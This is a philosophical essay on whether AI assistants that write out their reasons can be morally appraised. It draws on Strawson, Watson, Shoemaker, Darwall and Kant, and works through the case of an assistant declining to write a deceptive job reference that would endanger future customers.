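# Can AI systems that weigh considerations be morally appraised?

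## What it means to appraise an agent morally

To appraise an agent morally is to judge the agent, and not just an outcome, as morally good or bad for its conduct or character. People do this constantly, mostly without a theory. They admire a colleague who admits a mistake, for example, and think less of one who lets a junior take the blame. Philosophers who study moral responsibility ask when such judgements are appropriate and what capacities a being must have for them to make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry describes the usual view, which is that ordinary adults have these capacities and that very young children and non-human animals do not.

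Some AI systems can now write out the considerations for and against a request before they act on it. In a person, this would count as evidence of character. These systems are language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text and usually trained further to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools.

Suppose the owner of a small electrical firm asks an AI assistant of this kind to write a job reference for a departing electrician. The year before, he certified a rewired flat as safe without testing it, and a tenant got a severe shock. The owner likes him and wants him to find work, so she tells the assistant to leave out the incident and call his safety record excellent. Before replying, the assistant writes that the owner has a legitimate interest in a usable letter, but that the letter she wants would deceive an employer who relies on it, and that people in the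 homes where the electrician works next could get hurt. It then declines to write the letter.

### Four ways of judging the assistant

A reviewer may rate only the reply itself, giving it a high mark because it was polite and kept a dangerous letter out of circulation. She would have to give the same mark to the same words if a crude keyword filter had produced them.

An engineer might send an assistant a thousand similar requests and count how often it declines, to learn how far a firm can rely on it. This measures its reliability as a tool. A circuit breaker that trips at the right current 999 times in 1,000 is a good breaker, but nobody thinks well of it in the way they think well of an honest person. When an engineer calls a model "honest", he may mean only that it passes a test like this.

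Appraising an agent's character is different because it treats the refusal as a sign of what the assistant is like, for example that it is truthful or considerate of strangers. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher Susan Wolf wrote that when people find someone worthy of praise or blame, they look beyond the moral quality of the event and "are judging the moral quality of the individual herself".

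An agent is accountable if other people may demand certain conduct of it and blame it for failing to comply. If the assistant had written the letter and a householder had died, her family would have a complaint against the owner, and perhaps against the company that sells the assistant. Whether the assistant is accountable depends on whether they would also have a complaint against the assistant itself.

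Causing a harm does not settle whether an agent is morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causal from moral responsibility with the case of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful whether she is to blame for it. A faulty breaker can also cause a fire, but the question of blaming the breaker does not arise.

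### Reasons, deliberation and moral agents

Each of the three considerations the assistant mentions is a normative reason, meaning that it counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on it. The danger to future customers counts against the letter even if the owner never thinks about it. A motivating reason is a consideration on which an agent actually acts. A person can know of a normative reason without being motivated by it. For example, a human clerk might know that the letter would endanger strangers but refuse only because she fears a lawsuit. She does the right thing, but she doesn't act on the best reasons for doing it, and most people would admire her less once they knew that.

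Deliberation is comparing considerations for and against the available actions in order to settle what to do. Someone who has already decided and then lists pros and cons has not deliberated in this sense, however good the list. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture that shaped most later work on responsibility, describes an optimist about free will who insists that the reasons people think they have are often their real reasons and not rationalisations. "Often" is accurate for humans, but how often the considerations a language model writes down actually settle its action is an open empirical question.

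A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does, which is close to the definition in Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). Semler shows that philosophers have used the term loosely. Some apply it to any being that has moral obligations, and others to any being that is competent in moral matters, self-governing, or answerable to others. A being can meet at least some of these criteria without meeting the others, so the claim that an AI system "is a moral agent" can be true on one usage and false on another. Semler also distinguishes moral agency from agency in general, which requires only that a being acts and does not merely behave. She points out that toddlers act but are not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

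A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally and whom others can wrong. The same toddler is clearly a moral patient. Being a patient is separate from being an agent, so whether anyone could wrong the assistant does not directly affect whether anyone could praise it.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers dispute the distinction between appraising someone's character and holding them to account. Its standard form comes from Gary Watson's 1996 paper "Two Faces of Responsibility", a reply to Wolf. She had criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever they do from their real selves, which roughly means acting as their values direct. She argued that such theories support only a superficial judgement, since they attribute a bad act to a bad self without considering whether the person could have come to have better values. Watson thought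 that she had conflated appraising character with holding to account.

One of them is attributability. An action is attributable to an agent when it comes from the agent's values and so discloses where the agent stands. Watson held that judgements of this kind go deep and are central to ethical life; he called them aretaic, from the Greek for excellence, because they concern virtues and faults. The other is accountability, in which people make demands on one another and respond adversely when someone fails to comply. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, puts the contrast in plain terms: the first turns on whether an action expresses who someone is and what she values, the second on whether others can fairly apply sanctions to her for it. (Stephen Darwall draws a related line between esteem for a person's excellence and recognition of a person's standing.)

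In practice, fairness separates accountability from attributability. Watson gives the example of a person whose "squalid circumstances" made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the standards that others hold him to. His cruelty is still attributable to him, so the appraisal of his character stands. But it may be unfair to make him suffer for it, so accountability may have conditions that attributability does not. T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and others whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups as attributionists disagree, holding that once an action properly reflects on an agent, blame requires nothing more.

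Accountability also requires someone to be accountable to. *Holding others responsible* starts from Watson's remark that responsibility relates an agent, the thing the agent is responsible for, and the others to whom the agent is responsible. In the electrician's case, these others might be the client who gave the instruction, the employer who would have relied on the letter, or a householder who has never heard of any of them, and their claims conflict. Attributability does not require anyone to whom the agent is responsible, since even a hermit can be cruel or kind.

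David Shoemaker thinks two kinds of responsibility are too few, and in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) he adds answerability, which concerns an agent's judgements about reasons. To be answerable for something is to be open to the demand "why did you think that worth doing?", which calls for a justification rather than just a causal history. *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015) ties each kind to its own emotions and capacities. Attributability concerns character, to which we respond with admiration or disdain. Answerability goes with pride and regret, and with the capacity to govern one's conduct by one's judgement of what various reasons are worth. Accountability rests on the ability to regard other people, and its characteristic emotion is anger at being slighted. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that someone may be responsible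 in one of these ways but not another, and so be open to some responses but not others, which is the consequence that matters most for unusual agents.

He uses cases to argue that an attitude can reflect a person's character without reflecting their judgement. In one, the mother of a serial killer judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. He argues that it would be pointless to demand that she justify her care, because it does not rest on reasons, yet it plainly reflects who she is. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply that borrows his title, Smith (2012) argues that the care does rest on a reason. If the woman had given the boy up at birth and never seen him again, she would presumably not feel this way, so their shared history is her reason, whether or not she would cite it. Smith concludes that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility,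 and that accountability is just answerability where the agent has broken a specific obligation to someone. She also concedes that she sees no way to settle the disagreement over such cases rationally.

The dispute affects what we need to find out about the assistant. If Shoemaker is right, there are three inquiries, and a system could pass one and fail the others. If Smith is right, we need to ask only whether the refusal reflects evaluative judgements for which it makes sense to demand a justification. Smith points out that a person can sincerely profess a belief in equality and still treat someone's race as a reason not to hire him, so avowed beliefs do not settle what someone in fact regards as a justifying consideration. This applies especially to AI models, whose stated considerations are also avowals.

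### The participant and the objective stance

Strawson approached responsibility by considering what it is like to deal with other people. He observed that everyone cares a great deal whether others act out of goodwill, contempt or indifference. In his example, if someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, the pain may be as sharp as if he had done it out of malice, but only the malice brings out a certain kind of resentment. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes. They rest on a demand that others show some degree of goodwill or regard. Related attitudes include indignation, which is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt, which a person feels when she holds herself to the same demand.

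Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea that can quiet resentment, which Watson later called excuses and exemptions. Excuses such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" show that this particular injury carried no ill will. The man remains an ordinary member of the community, open to resentment next time. "He's only a child" is an exemption. The child may have meant exactly what he did, but others cannot yet reasonably hold him to the full demand for good will, so resentment toward him is out of place.

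People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward those who are exempt, and the participant attitude in ordinary dealings. Many later writers call these two stances. To take the objective stance toward someone is to see him as a case for policy or treatment, someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This stance can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or the love that two adults feel for each other. Strawson thought that one can talk and even negotiate with a person seen this way, but can only pretend to reason with him. He admitted that his dichotomies were crude. The stances are not wholly exclusive, and people sometimes view a normal adult objectively, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement.

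An AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its makers manage and train it, which is a clear case of the objective stance. But its users give it reasons, hear reasons back and sometimes change their minds, which looks much like the reasoning that Strawson reserved for participants. How people treat an assistant can't by itself settle whether it can be morally appraised, since people also get angry at objects that are not moral agents, such as printers. The answer depends largely on what happens when the assistant weighs considerations.

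### How a language model comes to weigh considerations

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton stress that the underlying language model learns from very large amounts of data through generic algorithms, without explicit guidance or pre-programmed rules. Nobody writes in a rule, for example, that ranks honesty above a client's convenience.

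In this first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that in fact came next. It adjusts the network's parameters θ, which number in the billions, so as to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

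a penalty that grows whenever the model gave the actual token $x_t$ a low probability. The texts include reference letters, advice columns, accident reports and arguments about lying. To predict them well the network has to pick up which considerations people raise in which situations and how they tend to resolve them. Because it has many layers, Chai and Railton note, it can hold higher-order patterns that work somewhat like categories, on top of simple associations between words. At this point, though, the model would continue a dishonest reference as readily as a principled refusal, depending on how the text began.

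Further training changes which answers the model is likely to give. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to assign each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of people preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow and have a model criticise, revise or compare draft answers against that text, then use the results as training material. This further training probably contributes a great deal to the assistant's refusal and to its mentioning the danger to strangers at all.

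The lines that the assistant wrote before declining are a chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer or action. The model produces one token at a time, and each token joins the input for the next, so a sentence about injured householders can change the probability of everything after it. Developers strengthen the habit of writing such text by rewarding models for correct final answers, which favours whatever intermediate text helps produce them. The written considerations can therefore affect the decision, but are not guaranteed to. Chai and Railton leave open how far such systems can get toward genuine logical or counterfactual reasoning.

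A language model can act by using tools. It writes a command in a set format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result comes back as text. An assistant with access to the firm's files and mail could look up the incident report, draft the letter and send it. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, planning, learning from feedback and doing all this without outside control. On their account, even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has some claim to being an agent, and a tool-using assistant ranks much higher on these dimensions. They add that humans still set most of these systems' goals, leaving the systems free mainly to choose sub-goals and means.

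### What could be praised

The assistant's training history alone cannot show that it deserves no praise for the refusal. The people who built the assistant chose the feedback and wrote the principles, and if the refusal merely carries out their policy, the credit is theirs, as credit for a good circuit breaker goes to its designer. But upbringing also explains a good deal of human honesty, and no one concludes that an honest woman's parents deserve all the praise for what she does at fifty.

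The kind of responsibility determines what might be left to appraise. Admiration would require the assistant to have a stable trait, such as a concern for truth, that the refusal expresses. Under answerability, we would appraise the assistant's judgement that the risk to strangers outweighs the client's wish for a flattering letter. Gratitude from a householder who learned of the episode would be fitting only if the assistant had shown some regard for people like her, and mentioning her in a chain of thought is weak evidence of that.

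Minimally decent behaviour does not seem to earn praise, although minor wrongs can earn blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Declining to lie about a man who leaves wiring untested is close to minimal decency. A human clerk who refused her employer might be risking her job, which would make her refusal more than merely decent, but it is hard to name anything comparable that the assistant risks. So even if the assistant is a responsible agent, it may have done only what it should and deserve no special credit.

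It is also unclear what the praise would apply to. Someone who praises the assistant could mean the network, the character that training gave it, or this one run of reasoning about this one letter. The same network may be running thousands of conversations at once, and under other instructions it may write as a quite different character. The question hardly arises with a human clerk, who has one body, one memory and one life.

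## Appraising character and acting for a reason

The same people often say both that everyone deserves respect and that you have to earn it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall took up this conflict in his paper "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977). In a passage that Lingle quotes in *Rethinking Respect*, he asked "how could respect be something which is due to all persons?", given that some people seem to deserve our respect and others don't. Someone who calls for respect for everyone is presumably not asking us to stop thinking better of honest people than of dishonest ones.

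Darwall argued that the word "respect" covers two attitudes. One, which he called appraisal respect, is the attitude in question when we ask whether to think well of an AI assistant for refusing to write a dishonest reference.

### Esteem and recognition

Appraisal respect is esteem. Mordacci's *A Short History and Theory of Respect* quotes Darwall's definition of it as a positive appraisal of someone "either as a person or as engaged in some particular pursuit". It comes in degrees, and people can gain or lose it. The owner of the electrical firm may once have respected her electrician highly for his work, but when she learned that he had certified a flat without testing it, she had good reason to respect him less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes a closely related attitude that the philosopher Hudson calls evaluative respect. It depends on how far someone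 meets certain standards, and a person can feel it without expressing it.

Darwall's term covers only favourable appraisal. Disdain is its unfavourable counterpart, and whatever makes an agent eligible for one should make it eligible for the other.

Recognition respect means "giving appropriate consideration or recognition to some feature of its object" when deciding what to do. People can respect the law, a neighbour's rights or a friend's decision in this sense without having a high opinion of it. Lingle points out that we can respect a decision we think is poor simply by not interfering with it.

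Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, gives an example of how such respect enters deliberation. Parents may reasonably give no weight in itself to their one-year-old daughter's dislike of a healthy food such as broccoli. But if they are still pressing it on her when she is middle-aged, her not wanting it is a reason to stop. Her wishes now count because they are those of an independent person, not because she has earned this by being good at anything.

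Writing the reference involves both kinds of respect. The new employer will rely on the letter, and the owner should give that weight in deciding what to put in it. If she left out the shock, she would be taking advantage of the employer's trust. She must also be fair to the electrician and not invent faults, however little she now thinks of his work.

People earn much of their moral esteem by taking others into account when they deliberate. When a clerk refuses to write the letter, we think well of her partly because she gave the safety of strangers its proper weight. An assistant could earn the same esteem only if it can give weight to a consideration in whatever sense makes the clerk admirable.

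### Why appraisal respect is for persons

Darwall restricted appraisal respect to persons and their features. We may admire a sunset or a well-made circuit breaker, but on his account we can't respect either in this way.

The restriction makes sense given which features of people earn this kind of esteem. If the electrician had excellent colour vision, it would help him tell wires apart and make him better at the job, but nobody would respect him for it. People would respect him for testing every circuit even when he knew that nobody would check, because that would show what he thought was worth his trouble. Philosophers who write about virtue commonly hold that traits such as honesty and conscientiousness are dispositions to act for certain reasons, not just to do certain things. Two electricians might both test every circuit, one because he cares about the tenants and the other because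 his employer has put a camera in the van. Their characters differ, even though they behave alike as long as the camera works.

If this is the right view of character, sunsets and breakers can't be morally appraised because they don't act for reasons, not because they aren't human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that respect is general in a way that love is not. If I respect something because it has a certain feature, I am committed, other things being equal, to respecting anything else that has it. So people who respect the clerk because she refused for the strangers' sake can't deny that respect to an assistant that did the same merely because it runs on a computer. They would have to show that the assistant did something different, such as producing a refusal without refusing for anyone's sake.

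Mordacci takes a broader view of this kind of respect. He thinks it descends from an older, hierarchical attitude toward those who are superior in strength, rank, skill or virtue. In Sophocles' *Aias*, for example, Odysseus argues that the Greeks should bury Aias, who had tried to kill their leaders, because he was a generous and talented warrior. Mordacci also wants a theory of respect that can extend to animals, the environment and even artefacts. On a view like this, a programmer can easily respect an AI system that writes better code than she does. But respecting something for its superior power or skill, as a sailor might respect the sea, is not the same as appraising its moral character.

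### Lingle's objections

Lingle thinks Darwall misdescribed the attitude of esteem. She complains that he defined it partly by its objects. If esteem is just positive appraisal directed at a person, the restriction to persons is arbitrary, and only an accident of language stops us from "respecting" a sunset. She also points out that positive appraisal is part of admiration, appreciation and plain approval. On Darwall's definition, I would have to respect everyone I approve of, but approving of someone doesn't seem to imply respecting them.

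Her other two objections concern what it is like to respect someone. She imagines a man called Stony who admires the virtues of a woman called Saint and claims to respect her for them. But he is indifferent to what she thinks of him, and he takes her judgements of his conduct much as he would take a maths tutor's corrections. Lingle finds this incompatible with respect, because people want the good opinion of those they respect. She also says that she can see that Carolina Herrera is an excellent fashion designer, but can't sincerely say that she respects her as one. She concludes that judging someone worthy of respect is not enough for respecting them.

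She thinks Darwall mistook what leads us to respect people for what respect is. Positive appraisal is part of what leads us to respect someone, but respect itself is an inclination to take up their perspective on some range of matters because we value that perspective. A student who respects the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in this sense works hard to understand what she means, assumes she has her reasons when he disagrees with her, and finds her ideas turning up in his own papers.

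Most of this doesn't affect the question about AI, because the cases of Stony and Herrera and the point about approval concern the psychology of the person who respects someone. If Lingle is right, a user who rates an assistant's honesty highly but doesn't care at all what it thinks of him does not respect it. The assistant might still be worthy of respect, and we want to know whether it is. Her diagnosis even makes this question easier to isolate, because we can ask what an agent must be like for a positive appraisal of its character to be true without settling what more respect involves.

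Lingle's complaint about the objects of esteem is different. If only persons can be esteemed for their character by definition, someone could dismiss the AI question just by pointing out that the assistant is not a person. We should be suspicious of such a short argument. The view that character consists in dispositions to act for reasons answers the complaint, because it derives the restriction from what earns the esteem. It also leaves open whether anything besides a human being can have those dispositions.

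Lingle's own account also places a condition on the object, which must have a perspective to take up. She says that understanding someone's perspective means treating that person's views as connected and presumptively rational, and being able to extend them to new matters, as when you know that a friend will despise a joke before she hears it. Regular users can do something like this with an assistant, guessing which letters it will decline. But people can also learn to predict a spam filter, and they can't ask for its reasons for blocking a message and expect an answer that makes sense of it. So on her account, too, we need to know what it is to have a reason.

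### Kant's grocer

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because cheating would be bad for business. There is an excellent moral reason not to overcharge the child, who trusts him and can't check the bill. The shopkeeper acts in accordance with that reason, but he doesn't act for that reason.

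The grocer does act for a reason, namely profit, and so does the clerk who refuses only for fear of a lawsuit. Acting for a reason therefore does not earn praise by itself. If an assistant can act for reasons at all, and it declined to write the letter only because such refusals get high ratings, it would deserve about as much credit as the grocer.

We can't tell this grocer from one who cares about fairness by watching an ordinary day's trade, because the fair price is also the most profitable one. We need a case in which the two prices differ. Suppose a child is passing through town alone, will never come back and won't tell anyone what she paid. If the grocer overcharges her, that is evidence that he charged fair prices before because they were profitable.

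Kant held the demanding view that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. But a grocer who charges a child fairly, thinking only "she's six and she trusts me", is responding to something that makes overcharging wrong, even if he never thinks about duty. Many philosophers would give him credit for that, and Nomy Arpaly has built a theory of moral worth on this idea.

The grocer's case also bears on how much we need to know about an agent before we appraise it. People often call a single act generous without knowing whether the person who did it is usually generous. So even an assistant with no settled traits might do something that merits appraisal, provided it acted for a reason.

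### When the right consideration has its effect by accident

A reason can cause what a person does without her acting for that reason. Donald Davidson gave the standard example in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realises that he could be if he let go. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his hand to open, but he didn't let go for that reason or for any other. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

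Something similar can happen when the outcome is good. A clerk who has agreed to write the electrician's letter pictures an injured householder. Her hand shakes, and she knocks a mug of tea into the keyboard. Thinking about the danger to strangers has stopped the letter from going out, but the clerk hasn't refused to write it.

Philosophers have not agreed on what makes a causal chain the right kind. At the least, the consideration has to bring about the action because the agent takes it to count in favour of acting that way. Darwall's discussion of the philosopher Jonathan Dancy helps clarify this condition. Followers of David Hume such as Michael Smith use "motivating reason" for the psychological state that directs a person toward a goal, whereas Dancy uses it for the supposed fact in the light of which she acts. Darwall thinks their quarrel is partly about words, but he agrees with Dancy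 that taking something as a reason differs from having a goal, and that it is central to action in a way Humeans tend to miss. When people deliberate, they normally reason from facts such as "someone could get hurt", while their desire that nobody get hurt stays in the background.

A language model's refusal could easily result from a deviant chain. Suppose that the words "severe shock" in the owner's request make a refusal more likely because similar words often came before refusals in the text the model learned from. The danger to strangers would then be a cause of the refusal, and the model might even mention it in its chain of thought, but the model would not be refusing because the danger counts against writing the letter. One way to check is to have the owner ask instead for a frank letter that tells the new employer about the shock, so that the danger to householders counts in favour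 of writing. If the model refuses this request too, it was probably responding to the words.

An agent that cannot state its reasons may still have had them. Darwall notes that a person who still wants something after forgetting why can sensibly treat the desire as evidence that she had reasons.

### A scorer with three inputs

A very simple program can seem to weigh considerations. Suppose that a firm screens requests by giving each one a score from 0 to 1 for dishonesty ($d$), for danger to other people ($r$) and for benefit to the client ($b$). The program declines a request when

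$$3d + 2r - 4b > 0.$$

For the owner's original letter, all three inputs are 1, so the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and the program declines. If the electrician were applying for a desk job, where his carelessness would put nobody at risk, danger would be 0, the total would be −1, and the program would comply. With danger at $r$ and the other two inputs held at 1, the total is $2r - 1$, so the decision changes when danger passes 0.5. Danger therefore makes a difference to this program, and we can calculate exactly how much.

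Other requests show how little that amounts to.

| Request | Dishonesty | Danger | Client benefit | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering letter, electrical job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Declines |
| Flattering letter, desk job | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Complies |
| Frank letter that reports the shock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Declines |
| Truthful letter that includes the tenant's medical details | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 | Complies |
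| Accurate instructions for bypassing a safety cut-out | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | Complies |

The frank letter scores 1 for danger because it concerns a dangerous incident, and 0 for client benefit because the owner will get nothing from it but an argument with the electrician. The program therefore rejects the request for the one letter that would protect people. A programmer could fix this by redefining the input as the danger that the letter would add, which would lower the score to 0 and make the program comply. But whoever assigns that number must first work out whether the danger counts for or against the letter. That step requires an understanding of reasons, and the program only does the addition that follows it.

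In the case of the medical details, the program has no input for privacy, so it can't detect anything wrong with the request. A person who had never thought about medical privacy could still see that the tenant wouldn't want strangers reading about her injuries.

The safety cut-out exposes a fault in the weights, which let a client's convenience outweigh somebody's life. If a critic points this out, the program cannot consider the criticism and revise its weights, but an engineer can. If the engineer raises the weight on danger from 2 to 5, the total becomes 1 and the program will decline.

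The scorer can't weigh reasons because there are specific things it can't do, not because it computes. A neuroscientist might also describe what goes on in a clerk's brain with numbers, and it wouldn't follow that the clerk has no reasons. So it is too quick to conclude, as some people do, that a language model can't weigh reasons because it too only multiplies and adds, with billions of weights instead of three. Whether a far larger computation can do what the scorer can't is an open question that we have to investigate. Size alone doesn't show that it can, since a scorer with a million inputs could still fail at the first case its designers had not foreseen.

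### How much acting for a reason requires

Philosophers disagree about what an artificial system must do to act for reasons. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* discusses a fairly undemanding standard that Patrick Butlin proposed. It concerns model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the likely outcomes of its actions and how valuable those outcomes are, and then chooses actions on that basis. Butlin argues that such a system acts for reasons because it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on those facts. The scorer doesn't meet even this standard, because it doesn't represent what would happen if someone sent the letter.

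Dung replies that Butlin has described goal-directed control, which falls short of acting for reasons. He contrasts it with habitual control, in which a system learns which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations but doesn't represent the results it aims at. An assistant that declines to write false references only because training penalised it for writing them would be acting from habit in this sense. One that represents the injury a false reference might lead to, and chooses accordingly, would be exercising goal-directed control.

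Dung adds two conditions. The system must have beliefs, meaning structured states of information that it can combine with one another and with different goals, and that it adjusts in light of new evidence. It must also be able to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them as a result. He worries that weaker conditions would count far too many processes as acting for reasons. When I pick up a cup, my brain calculates how hard to grip it, but I can neither reflect on those calculations nor consciously experience them, and it would be odd to call them my reasons. Dung claims only that meeting both conditions is enough for acting for reasons, and leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to do so. He doesn't require consciousness, though he grants that this is controversial.

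Dung requires an agent to be able to reflect on its reasons, but not to do so every time it acts. This requirement doesn't exclude a driver who brakes for a child, who acts for a reason but has no time to reflect on it. Asked afterwards, she would say that there was a child in the road, and if it turned out to be a cardboard cut-out, she would agree that she hadn't needed to brake.

A demanding standard is more plausible for moral appraisal than for action in general, since a toddler reaching for a biscuit may well act for a reason without being a moral agent. But the standard shouldn't require much philosophical sophistication. Many kind people have never thought of their reasons as reasons, and what matters is how they handle considerations in practice. They know which way a consideration counts, and they drop it when someone shows them that it doesn't apply.

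### Four tests for weighing considerations

If "weighs considerations" means only that some input affects the output, then both the three-input scorer and a set of kitchen scales weigh considerations. The four tests below are meant to rule out such trivial cases. They synthesize the arguments above, but none of the philosophers discussed here proposes them as a set. An agent weighs a consideration, in the sense relevant to moral appraisal, if it can pass all four tests for that consideration.

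Sensitivity is the easiest test to pass, and the scorer passes it. The agent's action should change when the consideration changes enough to matter and everything else stays the same, but not when something irrelevant changes, such as the electrician's surname. The test concerns what the agent does, not what it writes about its reasons.

The agent must also treat the consideration as a reason, which means that the consideration affects the action through what it counts for or against. If the danger to householders starts to count in favour of a letter, it should push the agent toward writing one. If the new employer already has the full incident report, the letter can no longer hide the shock from him, and the worry about deceiving him should matter much less. The scorer doesn't meet this condition, as the frank letter showed, and neither does the clerk who spilled her tea.

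Generality means that the agent can recognise the consideration in an unfamiliar form and combine it with others in ways it has not met before. An assistant that understands what is wrong with the electrician's reference should see the same problem in a glowing reference for a lifeguard who falls asleep on duty. It should also be able to notice a consideration that nobody listed for it, like the tenant's privacy. This is hard to test in language models because they learn from so much text that an experimenter can seldom be sure a case is new to them, so a correct answer may come more from memory than from understanding.

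Revision under criticism requires the agent to change how it weighs things in response to a good objection, and to hold firm against a bad one. Suppose the assistant says it won't write any letter that leaves out a fault. The owner might object that every reference leaves something out, and that a letter needn't mention that the electrician is often late. The assistant should respond to this fair point by narrowing its rule or explaining why the cases differ. If she just repeats her demand in capital letters, she has given it no reason to change anything. An assistant that gives way equally in both cases is yielding to pressure rather than revising its view.

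These are tests of capacity, so an occasional failure doesn't disqualify anyone. A stubborn man who ignores fair criticism usually could have listened, which is why we count his stubbornness as a fault. Failures that depend on superficial features of a request, like its wording, are better evidence that the capacity is missing. Experiments on models' reasoning can supply some of this evidence. The results may well differ from one consideration to another. A system might weigh danger, for example, but only mimic a concern for honesty.

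An agent can pass the tests without being good. Kant's grocer passes all four with respect to profit. He adjusts his prices when the market changes, knows that a cost counts against an option, spots opportunities in trades that are new to him, and listens when his accountant finds a mistake. We can still think poorly of him, because he could have given weight to the child's trust and didn't. A system that passed with respect to profit but could not give fairness any weight would be harder to judge. We might call it ruthless, or we might decide that it was no more open to moral criticism than a shark. So an agent is open to moral appraisal only if it can pass the tests for at least some moral considerations, whether or not it acts on them.

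## Darwall on holding one another to account

Most people would think less of the electrician who certified a flat without testing it, and they could do so without telling him or wanting anything from him. But the tenant who got the shock thinks he owed it to her to test the wiring and now has to answer to her for not doing it. Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) is about claims like hers. He argues that moral obligation, rights and responsibility all depend on people's authority to make demands of one another, and that anyone who makes a demand must credit the other person with a particular capacity. If Darwall is right, an agent could have an admirable character even if others could not hold it to account.

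### Two reasons to move a foot

In the book's best-known example, which Darwall (2007) revisits in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, someone is standing on your foot and you want to give him a reason to get off.

If a man is standing on your foot, you might get him to notice that you are in pain and to feel sympathy for you. He would then see your pain as a bad thing that there is reason to stop. This reason is agent-neutral, which means we can state it without mentioning who is to act on it. A passer-by who could pull him off you would have the same reason, and the man is only better placed to act on it. You wouldn't need to speak to him, since overhearing you whimper would be enough.

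You might instead demand that he get off your foot. You could do this as the person whose foot it is, claiming a right against him, or as a member of a moral community whose members expect one another to keep off each other's feet, or as both. The reason you give him is agent-relative, because it concerns what he is doing to you. If he accepts that you may demand this, he must also accept that you can justifiably complain if he doesn't move. Darwall calls such a reason second-personal, because it exists only where one person has the authority to make a demand of another.

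The two reasons can support different actions. *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism* (Miller 2014) quotes a passage of the book in which the man could shock two other people out of causing gratuitous pain by keeping his foot on yours. If all that matters is how much pain there is, and the pains are about equal, he should keep it there. But you demanded that he stop hurting you, and he doesn't meet that demand by preventing other people's pain.

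A rule can be strict and personal without being second-personal. Darwall imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet, and treats this as the weightiest of reasons, but denies that anyone, even God, has the authority to demand it of him. He can't consistently believe that you have a right to his keeping off your foot. Darwall thinks the man can't even believe he is morally obligated to keep off it, since on Darwall's view it makes no sense to have a moral obligation without being responsible to someone for meeting it. Logic also requires that I not hold contradictory beliefs, but you normally have no standing to complain if I do, unless we are trying to work something out together.

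An AI assistant could resemble this man. Its training might give it a rule against deceiving people who will rely on its letters, one the owner can't talk it out of, without giving it any grasp of the idea that the new employer is entitled to the truth. The employer could safely trust its letters, but the assistant would not be recognising his authority to demand anything.

### Four notions that define one another

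Darwall defines second-personal reasons together with three other notions.

| Notion | Definition | In the foot case |
|---|---|---|
| Practical authority | You have it over someone if he has a second-personal reason to comply with your valid demands and is responsible to you for complying | You are entitled to tell him to move |
| Valid demand | A demand that lies within your authority, and so gives him a second-personal reason and some responsibility to you | "Get off my foot" |
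| Accountability | He is accountable to you if you have the authority to make a valid demand of him, which gives him a second-personal reason to comply | He must answer to you if he stays |
| Second-personal reason | A reason that consists in, or derives from, a valid demand by someone with authority over him | Your demand counts in favour of his moving |

Each notion implies the other three, so the definitions are circular. Darwall accepts this and thinks none of the four can be derived from premises that don't already involve one of them. Miller quotes Darwall's slogan for this, "second-personal authority out, second-personal authority in". So a premise about what would be useful or good cannot show, on its own, that someone has authority or is accountable.

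If angry messages from users made an assistant more careful, we would have a reason to send them, but it wouldn't follow that the assistant was to blame for anything. Darwall would call the good effect a reason of the wrong kind, because it bears on whether to express blame and not on whether the assistant deserves it.

Because the definitions are circular, we can't use them to establish whether anyone has this authority. Darwall grants that a sceptic can understand what morality is supposed to demand and still deny that it gives anyone a genuine reason. His argument against the sceptic starts from what we commit ourselves to when we make any demand.

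### What a demand takes for granted

Saying "I name this ship" names a ship only if the speaker has the right to name it. Philosophers of language call the conditions under which such acts succeed felicity conditions, and Darwall applies the idea to demands. *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (Korsgaard 2007), a commentary on Darwall's book, lists three such conditions. Both parties must have authority, the person addressed must be competent to respond to the demand in the right way, and he must be accountable if he doesn't comply.

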